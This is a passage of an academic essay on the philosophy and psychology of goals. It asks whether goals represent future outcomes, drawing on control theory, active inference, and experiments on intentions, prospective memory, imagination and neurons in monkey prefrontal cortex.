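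Ward's criterion does not require the system to represent the outcome as later than the directive state either, although it is later. She uses "outcome" to mean the state of affairs that a directive state helps to bring about. She counts a honeybee's dance as a directive representation because it gets bees to a particular place, with no specified arrival time, by whatever flight the wind requires. Her criterion also does not require the outcome to be absent. The state that keeps Nora's cup level could qualify while the cup is level, since it would make her tilt her wrist differently depending on who bumped into her.

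Price's account can be read as stricter than Ward's, requiring that a behaviour serve different functions on different occasions before we need a represented goal to explain it. A system that only ever guides an animal back to its birthplace to mate would then have no goal to represent. Ward replies that if one state makes the animal swim in water and fly in the air, the representation explains how it gets home. This seems right, because an animal can have a goal even if it has only one.

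### A loop with a set point

A heating system shows how a state can direct behaviour towards an outcome without any representation of time. Somebody turns a thermostat to 20 degrees, which is its *set point*. The system repeatedly subtracts the temperature it reads from the set point:

error = set point − reading

The heating runs whenever the error is above zero. Here is what might happen on a winter morning:

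| Time | Set point | Reading | Error | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:00 | 20 | 17 | 3 | On |
| 7:00 | 20 | 19 | 1 | On |
| 7:30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | Off |
| 9:00, after somebody opens a window | 20 | 18 | 2 | On |

The times are there for the reader. The system has no clock, and its set point has no date. The set point also stays at 20 after the room has reached 20 degrees. If it disappeared at half past seven, the system could not respond to the open window at nine.

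The error indicates that the room is not yet warm enough, while the set point is the same whether the room is warm or cold. So a system can respond to the fact that its goal condition does not hold without including that fact in its goal. It is more natural to say that the system had a maintenance goal all morning than that it had a goal only while there was an error. On the second view, it would have lost its goal at half past seven and got it back at nine.

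The loop also suggests why Sam stops wanting to see Niagara Falls once he sees them, while the speaker who lives in Bolivia still wants to live there. Suppose we add a rule that deletes the set point when the error reaches zero. The system would then pursue 20 degrees only once, as Sam pursues the Falls. Without the rule, it keeps the room at 20 degrees, as the speaker keeps herself in Bolivia. Nora's goal needs a similar rule, or she would keep making tea. The set point is the same with or without the rule, so the difference between achieving a state and maintaining it can depend on what happens after the error reaches zero.

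Nora was certain at lunchtime that she would drink tea at four, but this did not end her goal. The loop can explain this too, because it compares the set point with the current reading, not with a forecast. Her goal can therefore end when she *already* has her tea rather than when she is sure of getting it, even though "already" is not part of the goal.

If the system also keeps a log and makes forecasts, the number 20 could appear as the current reading, yesterday's log entry, the forecast for noon or the set point. All four concern the same room temperature, and they correspond roughly to a perception, a memory, an expectation and a goal. The sensor determines the reading, the log preserves an earlier reading, and news of a cold front should change the forecast. The set point doesn't have to change in response to any of these, and the system runs the heating to bring the room to that temperature.

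### Memories as reference values

Nora has no dial for someone to set, so her set points must come from somewhere else. William Powers, who applied control engineering to psychology, proposed in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973) that living things act to make their perceptions match internal reference values, and that these values are stored perceptions that the nervous system replays. When a replayed perception serves as a set point, the person acts until her current perception matches it. If the same signal goes into the perceptual pathway instead, she remembers or imagines the thing and need not act on it.

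On this proposal, Nora's goal on Monday is a memory of tea playing a different role. This would explain how she recognises at four o'clock that she has what she wanted. She can compare the tea in her mouth with a stored taste because both are tastes, just as a thermostat can subtract 17 from 20 only because both are temperatures. The proposal also counts against the claim that goals must have future content, since a stored perception from the past can guide what Nora does next without representing the future.

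Like Plato's argument about thirst, the proposal has trouble with things people want for the first time, such as Sam's first view of Niagara Falls. Memory could still supply the parts of that goal, but it is harder to say which stored perceptions would make up the goal of world peace. So the proposal is more convincing for tastes, postures and familiar places than for abstract aims.

### Comparing possible futures

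An ordinary thermostat responds only to the present temperature. Suppose Nora wants her house to be at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. A simple timer could raise the set point from 15 to 20 at seven, but the house would still be cold then. The date in such a timer determines when the set point applies, much as Skibra thinks a date determines when to assess the content of a desire. A better system would calculate when to start heating. If the house is at 17 degrees and warms by 2 degrees an hour, reaching 20 will take an hour and a half, so the heating must come on at half past five. This system needs a clock, a target time and a forecast of what the heating will do.

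People make more complicated forecasts. The philosopher Andy Clark suggests that the brain selects actions by using counterfactual predictions, which are predictions of what would result from different actions, and *Extending the Predictive Mind* (Clark, 2022) applies this idea to planning. On Tuesday, Nora might compare filling the kettle, walking to a café, and waiting for her neighbour. Her predictions are about possible futures, but the goal she uses as a standard to compare them could be the timeless *Nora drinks tea*.

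Planning always requires representing possible futures, but only some plans require the goal itself to include a time. If Nora can make tea with the kettle by four or wait until seven for her neighbour to bring some, a goal of having tea at four would lead her to choose the kettle. She would make the same choice with a goal that included no time if she prefers the quicker of two successful plans. Including a time matters more when sooner is not better, as when she wants a cake to come out of the oven just as her guests arrive.

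### Goals as predictions

According to active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, goals are themselves predictions. The brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the mismatch between the two. The theory explains perception as revising the prediction, and action as moving the body until the prediction comes true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) illustrates this with a rat that presses a lever for food. The rat predicts that its hunger will pass, so it also predicts that it will press the lever, and it acts to make these predictions true. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024) call this kind of theory anti-Humean. Hume thought that action requires a desire as well as a belief, whereas active inference explains action with only a web of probabilistic beliefs.

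The theory has to explain how the predictions that act as goals differ from other predictions. Clark (2020), in *Beyond Desire*, accepts that one construct plays the roles of both belief and desire. On his account, desires are webs of prior "beliefs" that shape predictions, some of which can bring about actions. The usual explanation is *precision*, the weight the brain gives to a prediction or to sensory evidence. When the two conflict, the brain revises the prediction if the evidence has more weight; otherwise, the brain keeps the prediction and the body moves to fulfil it.

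Precision can't be the whole difference. Nora is surer that the sun will rise on Tuesday than that she will drink tea, but she does nothing to make it rise. Defenders of the theory can reply that predictions drive movement only when they are about the person's own body, because reflexes can make those predictions true. This is a good reply, but it means that a prediction is a goal because of its connection to action.

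The predictions that drive movement need not be about the future either. Yon and colleagues give the examples "I am holding the cup" and "I do not have low blood sugar". On this account, when Nora reaches for her cup, she falsely predicts that her hand is already on it, and her reflexes make the prediction true. Her goal represents its condition as actual and present, as a perception would. If the theory is right, both the future-content claim and the non-actuality claim are false of such goals.

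Yon and colleagues doubt this theory. They argue that one state cannot represent both that Nora's hand is by her side and that she would like it to be holding a mug. The theory therefore has to assume that her brain gives less weight to sensory evidence about her hand until she has finished moving. But people can monitor their movements as they make them, for example when something unexpected disturbs a reach they are guiding by sight. A thermostat does not have this problem, because it keeps its reading of 17 separate from its set point of 20.

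They also mention people with drug addictions, who may feel a strong compulsion to take a drug even when they expect it to be unrewarding. This is less of a problem for the theory, because these people could predict taking the drug without predicting that they will enjoy it.

Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer defend active inference in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022). They distinguish its models of movement, which need not include desires, from its models of decision-making, which do include them. In the decision models, an agent has two probability distributions, both of which are "beliefs" in the mathematical sense. One is a forecast of what the agent would observe if it took a given course of action, and the other represents what it prefers to observe.

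Suppose Nora's preference distribution gives tea 0.9 and no tea 0.1. These numbers measure how strongly she prefers tea, not how likely she thinks it is. If she fills the kettle, she predicts that the probability of tea is 0.95. If she stays in her chair, she predicts 0.05, since her neighbour might bring some. The models choose between courses of action partly by calculating a quantity called risk:

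risk(π) = Σₒ q(o | π) ln [q(o | π) / p(o)]

Here π is a course of action, o is a possible observation, q gives Nora's predictions and p gives her preferences. The risk is about 0.02 for filling the kettle and 1.99 for staying in her chair, so on this measure she should fill the kettle. (The full calculation also takes into account how informative her observations would be.)

If Nora learns that the tea tin is empty, her prediction of 0.95 should fall, but her preference of 0.9 can stay the same. So the preference behaves like a desire, whatever we call it in the mathematics. Yon and colleagues had already said that they would welcome a separation between belief-like and desire-like predictions, but that it would mean giving up part of the ambition to explain the mind through error-minimisation alone. That seems to describe the decision models fairly, since they distinguish goals from expectations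 by using two distributions in different ways.

In these models, a goal can include a time but does not have to. A modeller can give an agent the same preferences at every step, or change them from step to step when timing matters. Either way, the agent compares its preferences with predictions about the future.

### Hommel's minimal account

People have often taken Powers to mean that behaviour merely serves perception, and active inference has a similar emphasis. Hommel (2021), in *GOALIATH*, objects that what counts in evolution is doing the right thing, not perceiving it. He also tries to explain goals with as few assumptions as possible. For him, a goal is whatever enables an agent to do three things:

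- represent aspects of an action's outcome beforehand;
- respond to how far the actual outcome differs from the expected one;
- act differently in the same circumstances.

Hommel supports these conditions with different kinds of evidence. Before people make a movement that brings up a picture of a face, brain areas that process faces become active. People who press the wrong key in an experiment often press the right one straight afterwards, and when they don't, they tend to slow down on the next trial. People also respond differently to the same situation depending on their needs. For example, they are more likely to eat when they are hungry.

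The word "beforehand" specifies when the agent represents the outcome, but leaves open when she represents it as happening. *Anticipatory Control of Approach and Avoidance* (2013), a review of related research, identifies a goal with the "anticipated future consequences" of behaviour. The experiment with faces does not support this stronger claim. If the same brain areas also process the faces people see, activity in those areas before a movement suggests that a person represents a face, but not that she represents it as still to come. Hommel also acknowledges that such activity could be a by-product that does not help cause the movement.

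Hommel's theory explains how people can use past outcomes to select actions. Someone may first close her hand around a cup by accident. Her brain stores the movement together with codes for its effects, such as *grasp* and *cup*, in an event file. If these codes become active later, they tend to reactivate the movement. Goals consist of *selection criteria*, which are active codes that favour the event files that match them best. If the criteria are *grasp*, *cup*, *fast* and *little effort*, her brain may easily select the file for using her right hand. If the only criterion is *grasp*, files for using her left hand or even her foot match equally well, so her behaviour will vary more.

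Hommel compares his criteria to Powers's reference values, and like Powers he makes goals out of stored experience. The same codes serve perception and action, so a code for grasping does not by itself distinguish seeing a grasp from aiming at one. Criteria such as *edible*, *tasty* and *left* do not include a time. Hommel thinks a single action usually satisfies several criteria with different origins, as when someone who is hungry and wants company invites her friends to dinner. He concludes that it makes little sense to speak of one goal behind an action. If he is right, some criteria behind a dinner invitation could concern a time while others do not.

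### Outcomes in motor form

Some goals guide the details of movement. Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, argue that the motor system represents outcomes such as grasping as well as the movements of joints and muscles. Their evidence comes from experiments that vary the movement while keeping the outcome constant, or the reverse. With normal pliers, a person grasps something by closing her hand, but with reverse pliers, she has to open it. Some markers of motor processing correlate with the grasping in both cases. People can also make similar grasping movements to eat something or to put it somewhere, and some markers differ depending on the purpose.

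A correlation alone does not show that the motor system represents outcomes, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia also argue that information about outcomes guides motor processing. For example, the best way to pick up a heavy frying pan depends on whether one is going to carry it or empty it. Representing outcomes would also simplify the predictions that the motor system uses to correct a movement. Ward likewise uses a premotor state for grasping as an example of a directive representation, because that state can produce grasping through different movements.

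Butterfill and Sinigaglia distinguish motor representations from intentions by their format, as a line on a map differs from written directions for the same route. Unlike motor representations, intentions can be premises or conclusions in practical reasoning. Format also limits what can be represented. A map, for example, cannot represent that a mountain with an inaccessible summit is impossible.

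It is unclear whether a motor representation could distinguish "I will grasp the cup" from "I am grasping the cup". The evidence about pliers and frying pans can be explained without assuming that it could. Motor representations seem to include information about duration, since imagining moving an object takes about as long as moving it. But a representation can specify the order and duration of movements without specifying when they happen or that they lie in the future.

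Nora's dated intention must still fit her motor representation of reaching for the tea tin, or the two could direct her towards incompatible outcomes. Butterfill and Sinigaglia call the problem of explaining this fit the "interface problem". They suggest that an intention can refer to an outcome by deferring to a motor representation of it. Nora's intention could then determine when she reaches, while her motor representation specifies how to grasp the tin.

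### Too many goals

If what a state does is enough to make it a goal, too many things may have goals. Hommel discusses the vehicles that the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined in 1984, which are made from a few simple parts and move in response to things such as light. Observers would probably attribute goals to the vehicles, although they contain nothing that we could reasonably call a goal. Hommel's conditions exclude the simpler vehicles, which always react to the same stimuli in the same way, but they don't clearly exclude a thermostat. It stores a temperature that the room has not yet reached and responds to the difference. In a room at 19 degrees, it turns on the heating if it is set to 20 but not if it is set to 18.

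Ward's criterion is stricter. The Watt governor regulates a steam engine by linking a set of spinning arms to a valve. Ward denies that the angle of the arms represents how far the valve should open, because the angle can affect the valve in only one way. An ordinary thermostat might fail for a similar reason, since it can only turn the heating on and off. But the answer depends on how finely we distinguish behaviours. If we count 80 and 90 heartbeats a minute as different behaviours, the heart has more than one way to pump blood. Running the heating for ten minutes and for two hours might be different behaviours too.

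Ward considers two replies. We could distinguish behaviours only as finely as our explanation requires, but then whether something is a representation would depend on what we were trying to explain. Or we could count two behaviours as different only if the system that uses the representation treats them as different, but she acknowledges that this may be circular. Neither reply would exclude a building that reaches 20 degrees using heating, air conditioning or motorised blinds, depending on the weather.

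Requiring goals to have future contents would not solve this problem. The system that turns on at half past five to warm the house by seven has a target time and a forecast, but it doesn't seem much more likely to have goals than an ordinary thermostat does. Yon and colleagues distinguish systems that predict the future, such as animals, from those that do not, such as viruses. This distinction might exclude ordinary thermostats, but not the system with the forecast. We could also require a system to learn, or to weigh one goal against another. Both conditions concern what the system does, so they are compatible with the function claim.

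A harder problem is that some memories may count as goals. Suppose Nora once burned her mouth on very hot tea. Because she remembers this, she now cools her tea by adding milk, waiting or blowing on it. If she remembered burning herself on tea that was less hot, she would cool her tea further. Her memory contributes to a specific outcome through different behaviours, so it seems to meet Ward's criterion for a directive representation. Ward can accept this, because she allows that one state can both carry information and direct behaviour. But then her criterion does not distinguish goals from memories.

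A defender of the function claim can reply that Nora's memory and her goal have different effects. Her goal is to avoid burning her mouth. If she wanted to burn it instead, the same memory would lead her to drink her tea hotter. If she kept her goal but remembered a different temperature, she would just cool her tea by a different amount. So her goal determines the outcome she pursues, and her memory affects how she pursues it. This reply works if we describe the outcome as an unburned mouth. But if we describe it as tea at a certain temperature, her memory helps to determine the outcome too. The defender therefore needs a way to choose between these descriptions, and can't simply pick the one that matches Nora's goal.

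## Experiments on remembered, intended and imagined events

Nora's memory of burning her mouth and her goal of not burning it again both affect how she drinks her tea, so they are hard to separate from her behaviour alone. Psychologists can separate them better in the laboratory by giving people a text to memorise and varying only what they expect to do about it. If people respond differently to the same words, the cause must be the attitude or something that comes with it.

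### Scripts that people intend to carry out

Goschke and Kuhl introduced the best-known design of this kind in *Representation of Intentions* (1993). Participants memorised two scripts, which were short lists of actions for tasks such as setting a table ("spread the tablecloth", "distribute the cutlery") and clearing a messy desk. Some were then told that they would later carry out one of the scripts, and others that they would watch the experimenter do it. Nobody would perform the other script. Before the performance, participants saw single words and decided as fast as they could whether each had appeared in the scripts.

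People who were going to carry out a script recognised its words faster than the words of the neutral script, a difference called the *intention superiority effect*. People who were only going to watch did not show this effect.

The watching condition is the most useful part of the design. Like Nora when she merely expects tea, someone about to watch the experimenter set the table is thinking of a future event, nearly the same one as in the other condition. If representing an event as future were enough to make words about it more accessible, the watchers should have shown the effect too.

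But Altmann and Trafton (2002) point out that people performing a script have to recall the steps, whereas people watching it only have to recognise them, so performers have more reason to rehearse. The instruction stayed on the screen for two seconds, which is long enough to repeat a short phrase once. Altmann and Trafton think rehearsal could explain the whole effect without any special memory for goals, and they predict that the effect will shrink if people have less chance to rehearse.

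Goschke and Kuhl had tried to rule out rehearsal. Cohen (2002), in *The Intention Superiority Effect and Aging*, reports that they filled the time before the test with tasks such as counting backwards by threes. In their last experiment, they told everyone to expect a recall test on both scripts, and had some participants imagine both scripts for equally long. The effect remained, and people recalled the two scripts equally well at the end. These controls make rehearsal a less likely explanation, although participants could still have repeated a phrase to themselves before the counting started.

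Goschke and Kuhl concluded that intentions stay more active in long-term memory without deliberate effort. One of their experiments suggests that this activation is not constant. They asked people to stop the recognition test and begin the script when they thought fifteen minutes had passed. Words from the intended script had an advantage at the start of the interval and again just before people expected to act, but not in the middle. People presumably still intended to set the table during that middle period. If so, a goal often produces heightened accessibility, but a person can have the goal without it.

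Cohen looked for the effect in a task where remembering the intention would hinder performance. She gave people instructions such as "Put the marble in the plastic bag", followed by either "Do the task" or "Forget the task". They then named the colours in which 24 words appeared, three of them taken from the instruction. People tend to name a word's colour more slowly when the word's meaning is active in their minds. In four experiments, both young and older adults were slower with words from tasks they still had to do. This is good evidence that the effect is not just a strategy for doing well on the test, since keeping "marble" in mind made colour naming harder. It is less clear whether the intention made those words more active or the instruction to forget made the others less active.

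Alternatively, the effect may come from preparing to move. People remember a phrase such as "lift the cup" better if they act it out, and Freeman and Ellis (2003), in *The representation of delayed intentions*, considered whether planning to act it out has a similar benefit before they do so. If so, the experiments would be evidence about prepared actions more than about goals in general, since Nora can want tea before she has any idea which movements will get it.

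Whichever explanation is right, the speed of a response does not show what a goal represents. A person could recognise test words like "cutlery" and "spread" faster whether her intention had the content *I will set the table* or just *I set the table*. The experiments show that intending affects memory, but they were not designed to test whether an intention includes a tense.

### After the task is done

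If intending to perform a script makes it more accessible, performing it should change how accessible it is. Richard Marsh, Jason Hicks and Martin Bink tested this in 1998, in four experiments that Cohen describes. They replaced the recognition test with a *lexical decision task*, in which people decide whether a string of letters is a word. Before anyone had performed the script, response times differed by 40 milliseconds between people who were going to perform it and people who were going to watch it.

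After people had performed the script, the effect reversed, and they responded more slowly to its words than to neutral ones. Marsh, Hicks and Bink found the same reversal when each participant took one test before performing a script and another after performing a different script. If the experimenter interrupted the script halfway, its words stayed readily available, as they had been before the person started.

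Marsh, Hicks and Bryan (1999), in *The Activation of Unrelated and Canceled Intentions*, then found that cancelling an intention slowed responses just as completing it did. They also found the pattern with unrelated errands, so it does not depend on the actions belonging together. The table compares the results by whether the action was still to be done.

| The participant's situation | Is the action still to come? | Responses to its words, compared with neutral words |
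|---|---|---|
| Is going to perform the script | Yes | Faster (Goschke and Kuhl; Marsh, Hicks and Bink) |
| Is going to watch somebody perform it | Yes | No different (Goschke and Kuhl) |
| Has performed it | No, it is past | Slower (Marsh, Hicks and Bink) |
| Has heard that it is cancelled | No, it will never happen | Slower (Marsh and colleagues) |

These response times fit better with whether the person still has something to do than with when the event happens. Two of the situations involve a future action, but only the people who are going to perform it respond faster. Responses are slower for both completed and cancelled actions, even though a completed action is in the past and a cancelled one never happens.

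A defender of the future-content claim can accept all these results. She doesn't claim that every thought about the future is a goal, so the watchers are not a counterexample. She can also say that people stop representing an action as future when they complete it or learn that it is cancelled. None of these experiments included a maintenance goal, which would be a harder test because someone who is already keeping a cup level still has something to do.

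The evidence for slowing after completion is also weaker than the evidence for the advantage before it. In *Activation and Deactivation Processes in the Postponed Intention Paradigm*, Meilan repeated Goschke and Kuhl's procedure and found that once people had carried out the script, the advantage disappeared but responses did not become slower than normal.

In *Aftereffects and Deactivation of Completed Prospective Memory Intentions*, Möschl, Fischer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 36 studies of what happens to intentions after people complete them. (Prospective memory is remembering to do something later.) They point out that slow responses have two possible explanations. The finished script may have become less active, which makes its words harder to recognise. Or the words may bring the finished task back to mind, which distracts the person from judging whether they are words. Slowness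 could therefore be a sign of either low or high activation, and lexical decision times alone cannot show which. Most of the studies were small, with 9 to 40 people per condition or study.

In *Intention superiority effect*, Lebiere and Lee built a computer model that reproduces the results of Marsh, Hicks and Bink. In the model, an unfinished intention forms part of the context of the current goal, where it makes related memories easier to retrieve and unrelated ones harder. When the model completes the task, it removes the intention from that context, and the related memories become harder to retrieve. The model therefore explains the difference between intended and completed scripts by where it keeps a representation, without changing whether that representation is of a future or past event.

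An older finding suggests that a task can remain memorable even when nothing is left to do. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people recalled tasks that an experimenter had interrupted better than tasks they had finished, but other researchers had trouble repeating this. The psychologist Alan Baddeley got a clearer result in 1963 with anagrams. As Cohen reports, he told people the solution whenever they ran out of time, and they were still nearly twice as likely to recall the words they had failed to find. They no longer had those anagrams to solve, so the advantage can't have depended on representing the solving as still to come. (They may also have spent longer on the anagrams they failed, which would help them remember the words.)

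### Doing something twice, or not at all

People sometimes take a pill twice because they forget they have already taken it, or skip one because they wrongly think they have taken it. In both cases they know what to do but are mistaken about whether they have done it.

Gilles Einstein, Mark McDaniel and colleagues studied such errors in the laboratory in *Habitual Prospective Memory and Aging* (1998). Young and older adults did a series of short tasks and had to press a particular key exactly once during each. As with a daily pill, the instruction was always the same, and participants had to know whether they had already followed it during the current task. Some people left out the key press, and others repeated it. Older adults were especially likely to repeat it when another task divided their attention.

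The repetitions suggest that people can keep the content of an intention but forget that they have acted on it. This would be easy to explain if the mind stored *I press the key* separately from a record of pressing it. But people might also press the key again because the intention contains a mark such as *future*, which they sometimes fail to remove after acting.

Leaving out the key press is slightly more revealing, at least when the person thinks she has already pressed the key. She may really remember pressing it, but during the previous task. Her memory of the past is correct but misleads her because she needs to know *which* task the key press belonged to. Similarly, if Nora's memory of taking a pill were marked only as *past*, she couldn't tell whether she had taken today's pill or yesterday's. Habitual goals therefore require people to keep track of occasions, not just sort events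 into past and future.

A person can also repeat a finished action without thinking it is still to be done. In experiments by Bugg and Scullin (2013), people had to press Q whenever they saw either of two words, such as "corn" and "dancer", while doing another task. One group saw the words four times and the other never saw them. The experimenters then told everyone that this part of the study was over and showed both groups the words. Some people still pressed Q, and those who had never had a chance to press it did so more often than those who had pressed it four times.

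One might have expected the opposite, because practice strengthens the link between a word and a key press. The result held even when the experimenters explicitly cancelled the task. Scullin and Bugg (2013) describe a subtler sign that an intention persists. People respond more slowly to an old target word than to a comparable word that was never a target.

Möschl and colleagues discuss several explanations for repeated responses. The old target may automatically bring the action to mind, and a tired or distracted person may fail to hold it back, which would explain why distraction makes the errors more common. The person may also not remember what she has already done, but they think this accounts for only a small share of the errors in these experiments. If the automatic explanation is right, someone can press Q while knowing that the task is over. Her error then shows that an old instruction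 can still trigger a movement, but not that she still has the goal, let alone that she represents pressing Q as a future event.

One proposed explanation for the results of the group that had pressed Q four times is that performing an action leaves a memory of the occasion, and that people can attach a "stop tag" to the link between the word and the key press. People who never performed the action have no such memory, so the tag has less to attach to. The evidence is indirect, and Möschl and colleagues report mixed results on whether people can strengthen the tag by preparing for it. But if the proposal is right, the tag that ends an intention is a *directive* representation in Millikan's sense. Its function is to stop the person from responding, whereas a label such as *past* would describe when she responded.

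Marsh, Hicks and Bink made a similar suggestion about intentions that are still open. In Cohen's summary, they thought that intended material might carry an "intentional marker" that helps people bring it to mind. This would mark the material as intended but need not mark it as future. The experimenters did not observe either tag directly. Both are hypotheses about why people respond faster or make fewer errors, and a tag that also marked the material as future could probably explain the same results.

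Cancelling an intention slowed responses to a script's words just as completing it did, but left people *more* likely to press Q than completing it did. Möschl and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of experiment may measure different parts of an intention. Words from a script test access to what the person was going to do, while an old target tests the link between a signal and a response. The content could become less accessible quickly while the link lasted longer. If so, asking whether "the intention" has gone is too simple, because the parts of a goal state can stop working at different times.

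### Remembering an event and imagining one

Intending to do something often involves imagining it, and people can mistake what they imagined for what they did. In *Imagination Inflation for Action Events* (1998), Lyn Goff and Henry Roediger had people perform some simple actions and imagine or only hear about others. In a later session, the participants imagined various actions up to five times each. The more often they had imagined an action, the more likely they were to say afterwards that they had performed it in the first session. A person who pictures herself taking a pill may likewise later think she took it. These mistakes suggest that the mind does not always clearly mark imagined events as different from memories.

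Brain studies give another reason to think that remembering and imagining have a lot in common. In *Remembering the Past and Imagining the Future* (2007), Donna Rose Addis, Alana Wong and Daniel Schacter scanned people doing both. In some trials, participants saw a noun and had twenty seconds to remember a particular past event or imagine a future one connected with it. The event had to fall within a week, a year, or five to twenty years of the present. Participants pressed a button when they had an event in mind and spent the remaining time filling in the details, which let the researchers separate the search for an event from its elaboration. In other trials, people made up sentences or pictured objects, so that the researchers could subtract brain activity unrelated to events in the person's life.

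While people were searching for an event, both remembering and imagining engaged the left hippocampus, which is important for episodic memory, along with visual and spatial areas further back in the brain. Imagining the future also engaged the right hippocampus and parts of the frontal lobes. Once people were elaborating on their events, the two tasks engaged largely the same regions.

Schacter and Addis explain the overlap by proposing that people build imagined events from pieces of remembered ones. Nora can imagine tea in her neighbour's new kitchen by combining what she remembers of the neighbour, the tea and some other kitchen. Goals that nobody has yet achieved could get their contents in the same way, as long as the parts are familiar. This helps explain how someone can want something for the first time, which was a difficulty for Plato and Powers.

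Remembered and imagined events still differ in quality. Arnaud D'Argembeau and Martial Van der Linden found in 2004 that people's memories contained more sensory detail and a clearer setting than the future events they imagined. Events close to the present were also more detailed than distant ones, whether they were past or future. Vividness varies too much to be what marks an event as past. Nora may well picture this afternoon's tea more sharply than she remembers a cup she drank ten years ago, yet she still knows that this afternoon's tea hasn't happened.

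Comparisons between memories and imagined future events are also confounded, because the memories are both past and real. To address this, Addis, Schacter and colleagues (2009) took people, places and objects from participants' own memories and shuffled them into new combinations. Participants then imagined events with these combinations, sometimes in the future and sometimes in the past. Brain activity was broadly similar for the two kinds of imagined event, and it differed from activity during real remembering. So at least some of the apparent difference between future and past is probably a difference between imagining an event and recalling one.

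This fits Teroni's view that memory preserves information a person acquired earlier. If a made-up event set in the past resembles a made-up event set in the future more than it resembles a memory, then being about the past is not enough to make a state a memory. The scans cannot show whether the resemblance extends to content, because two mental states can depend on the same brain regions and represent different things. Researchers need finer measurements, such as recordings from single neurons, to tell whether the same cells respond when an animal has reached a place and when it is about to go there.

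The studies also provide little evidence about wanting. A participant who sees the word "dress" and imagines buying one next year is following an instruction and may not want a dress. The procedure doesn't commit her to bringing the event about, so the future events that people imagine in the scanner are not goals in Gollwitzer's sense. The results apply to goals only to the extent that people use the same kind of imagining when they have a goal. How much having a goal depends on such imagining is a separate question, and studies of patients who can hardly imagine future events help to answer it.

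### Whether imagined events include a tense

Brain scans can't tell us whether the pastness of an imagined event is part of its content or something that people add to it. Johannes Mahr, Joshua Greene and Daniel Schacter tested this more directly with 360 participants in three experiments, in *A Long Time Ago in a Galaxy Far, Far Away* (2021). They asked people to imagine a series of events that varied in four ways:

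- where the event happened (indoors or outdoors);
- the time of day (daytime or night-time);
- its temporal orientation (past or future);
- the day of the week (Monday or Friday).

The experimenters later tested what people could recall about each event. They reasoned that people tend to recall the parts of a single scene together. If Nora remembers imagining a picnic, she will probably also remember that it was outdoors and in daylight. If a scene's orientation to the past or future is as much a part of it as the daylight, people who recall the scene should usually recall its orientation too. If people instead add the orientation to a finished scene, they could easily recall the scene but forget whether they had set it in the past or the future.

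Recalling the location and the time of day only weakly predicted recalling the orientation, and did not predict recalling the weekday. Mahr and colleagues concluded that imagined events are probably not past or future in themselves, and that people can use much the same content to think about either.

This is the most direct experimental evidence against including the future in the content of an imagined event, and it fits both Kriegel's view that tense belongs to the attitude and Skibra's view that contents are timeless. But the experiments tested what people remembered of their imaginings. An orientation might have been part of the content when someone imagined the picnic, then faded faster than the rest because setting a picnic next year, unlike setting it in daylight, adds no visible feature to help her recall it. The experiments also found a weak relation between orientation and scene,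 so they do not show that the two are fully independent.

Mahr and colleagues counted the time of day as part of the scene, since daylight and darkness look different. The weekday was also a temporal feature, but it was separable from the scene. People may picture some times and merely stipulate others. If so, whether the content includes a time has no single answer, even for one imagined event.

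The results would extend to goals most easily if a goal were an imagined scene together with a motive to bring it about. Nora's orientation towards Tuesday's tea could then come from the motive, and the scene could be the same one she later remembers. But the participants had no reason to do anything about the events they imagined, and forgetting that an imagined picnic was in the future had no consequences for them. Somebody who intends to hold a picnic has to buy food and invite people, so she may remember better when it will be. Researchers could test this by combining the two kinds of experiment, having people imagine the same future event and telling only some of them that they will have to carry it out. If the people who intended the event remembered the scene only as well as the others did but its orientation much better, that would suggest that intending ties an event more closely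 to the future than imagining does. The tie could still come from their plans, as with Nora's dentist appointment, and not from the goal itself.

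## Recordings from neurons that carry past and future goals

Unlike brain scans, electrodes can record from individual neurons, but most such experiments use animals, which cannot report whether they are remembering a place or planning to go there. Researchers have to design the task to distinguish the two, by making the same place the animal's previous goal on some trials and its next goal on others.

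*Representation of future and previous spatial goals by separate neural populations* (Genovesio, Brasted and Wise, 2006) used such a task while recording from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that is important for choosing goals. *Determining Monkey Free Choice Long before the Choice Is Made* (Marcos and Genovesio, 2016) describes the task in detail. Two monkeys looked at a spot on a screen with empty squares above it, to its left and to its right. After a second, a symbol replaced the spot. When the symbol disappeared, the monkey had to look at one of the squares for a second. No symbol stood for any particular square. If the symbol was the same as on the previous trial, the monkey had to choose the same square again, and if it was different, one of the other two.

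Suppose the symbol is a red A and the monkey looks at the right-hand square. On a *repeat trial*, the red A comes up again, and the monkey earns a drop of fluid by looking right again. On a *change trial*, a new symbol comes up, and the monkey must look left or up. Both choices follow the rule, but the computer has picked one in advance to reward, so the monkey's first choice earns fluid only half the time. If the first choice is wrong, the monkey can then choose the other square. One monkey followed the rule on 92% of repeat trials and 96% of change trials, and the other on 88% and 83%.

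The table shows two idealised neurons over three successive trials. One fires most when the right-hand square was the previous goal, and the other fires most when it is the next goal.

| Trial | Symbol | Previous goal | Next goal | Neuron for the previous goal | Neuron for the next goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Red A again | Right | Right | Active | Active |
| Change | Blue B | Right | Left | Active | Quiet |
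| Change | Green C | Left | Right | Quiet | Active |

Only the change trials distinguish the two neurons. The proportion of repeat trials also helps separate past goals from future ones. The computer draws from three symbols, so about a third of trials are repeats. If the monkey divides its other choices evenly, each square is equally likely to be the next goal, whatever the last one was.

Genovesio and colleagues found neurons whose activity reflected either the previous goal or the next one, but rarely both. They concluded that essentially separate networks carry the two. The later analysis by Marcos and Genovesio, a separate count, started with 1,456 neurons, of which 887 were active enough to study. Of those 887, 143 (16%) favoured one square as the next goal soon after the symbol appeared on change trials.

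Genovesio and colleagues also conjecture that a person whose brain wrongly represented an accomplished goal as still pending might repeat the action or check it compulsively. A person who mistook a pending goal for an accomplished one might leave the action out, as people with dementia often do. People made both errors with the key they had to press exactly once per task. But these recordings don't show whether confusion between the two groups of neurons causes such errors, and repetition can have other causes. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* (Lebedeva, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that mice kept turning a wheel the same way when the other way would have brought more reward, and that they did so less when the experimenters inhibited part of the frontal cortex. The mice were also faster when they repeated a choice, which suggests readiness more than confusion.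 And a person who goes back to check the front door may remember locking it but doubt that the lock caught.

### How the two groups work together

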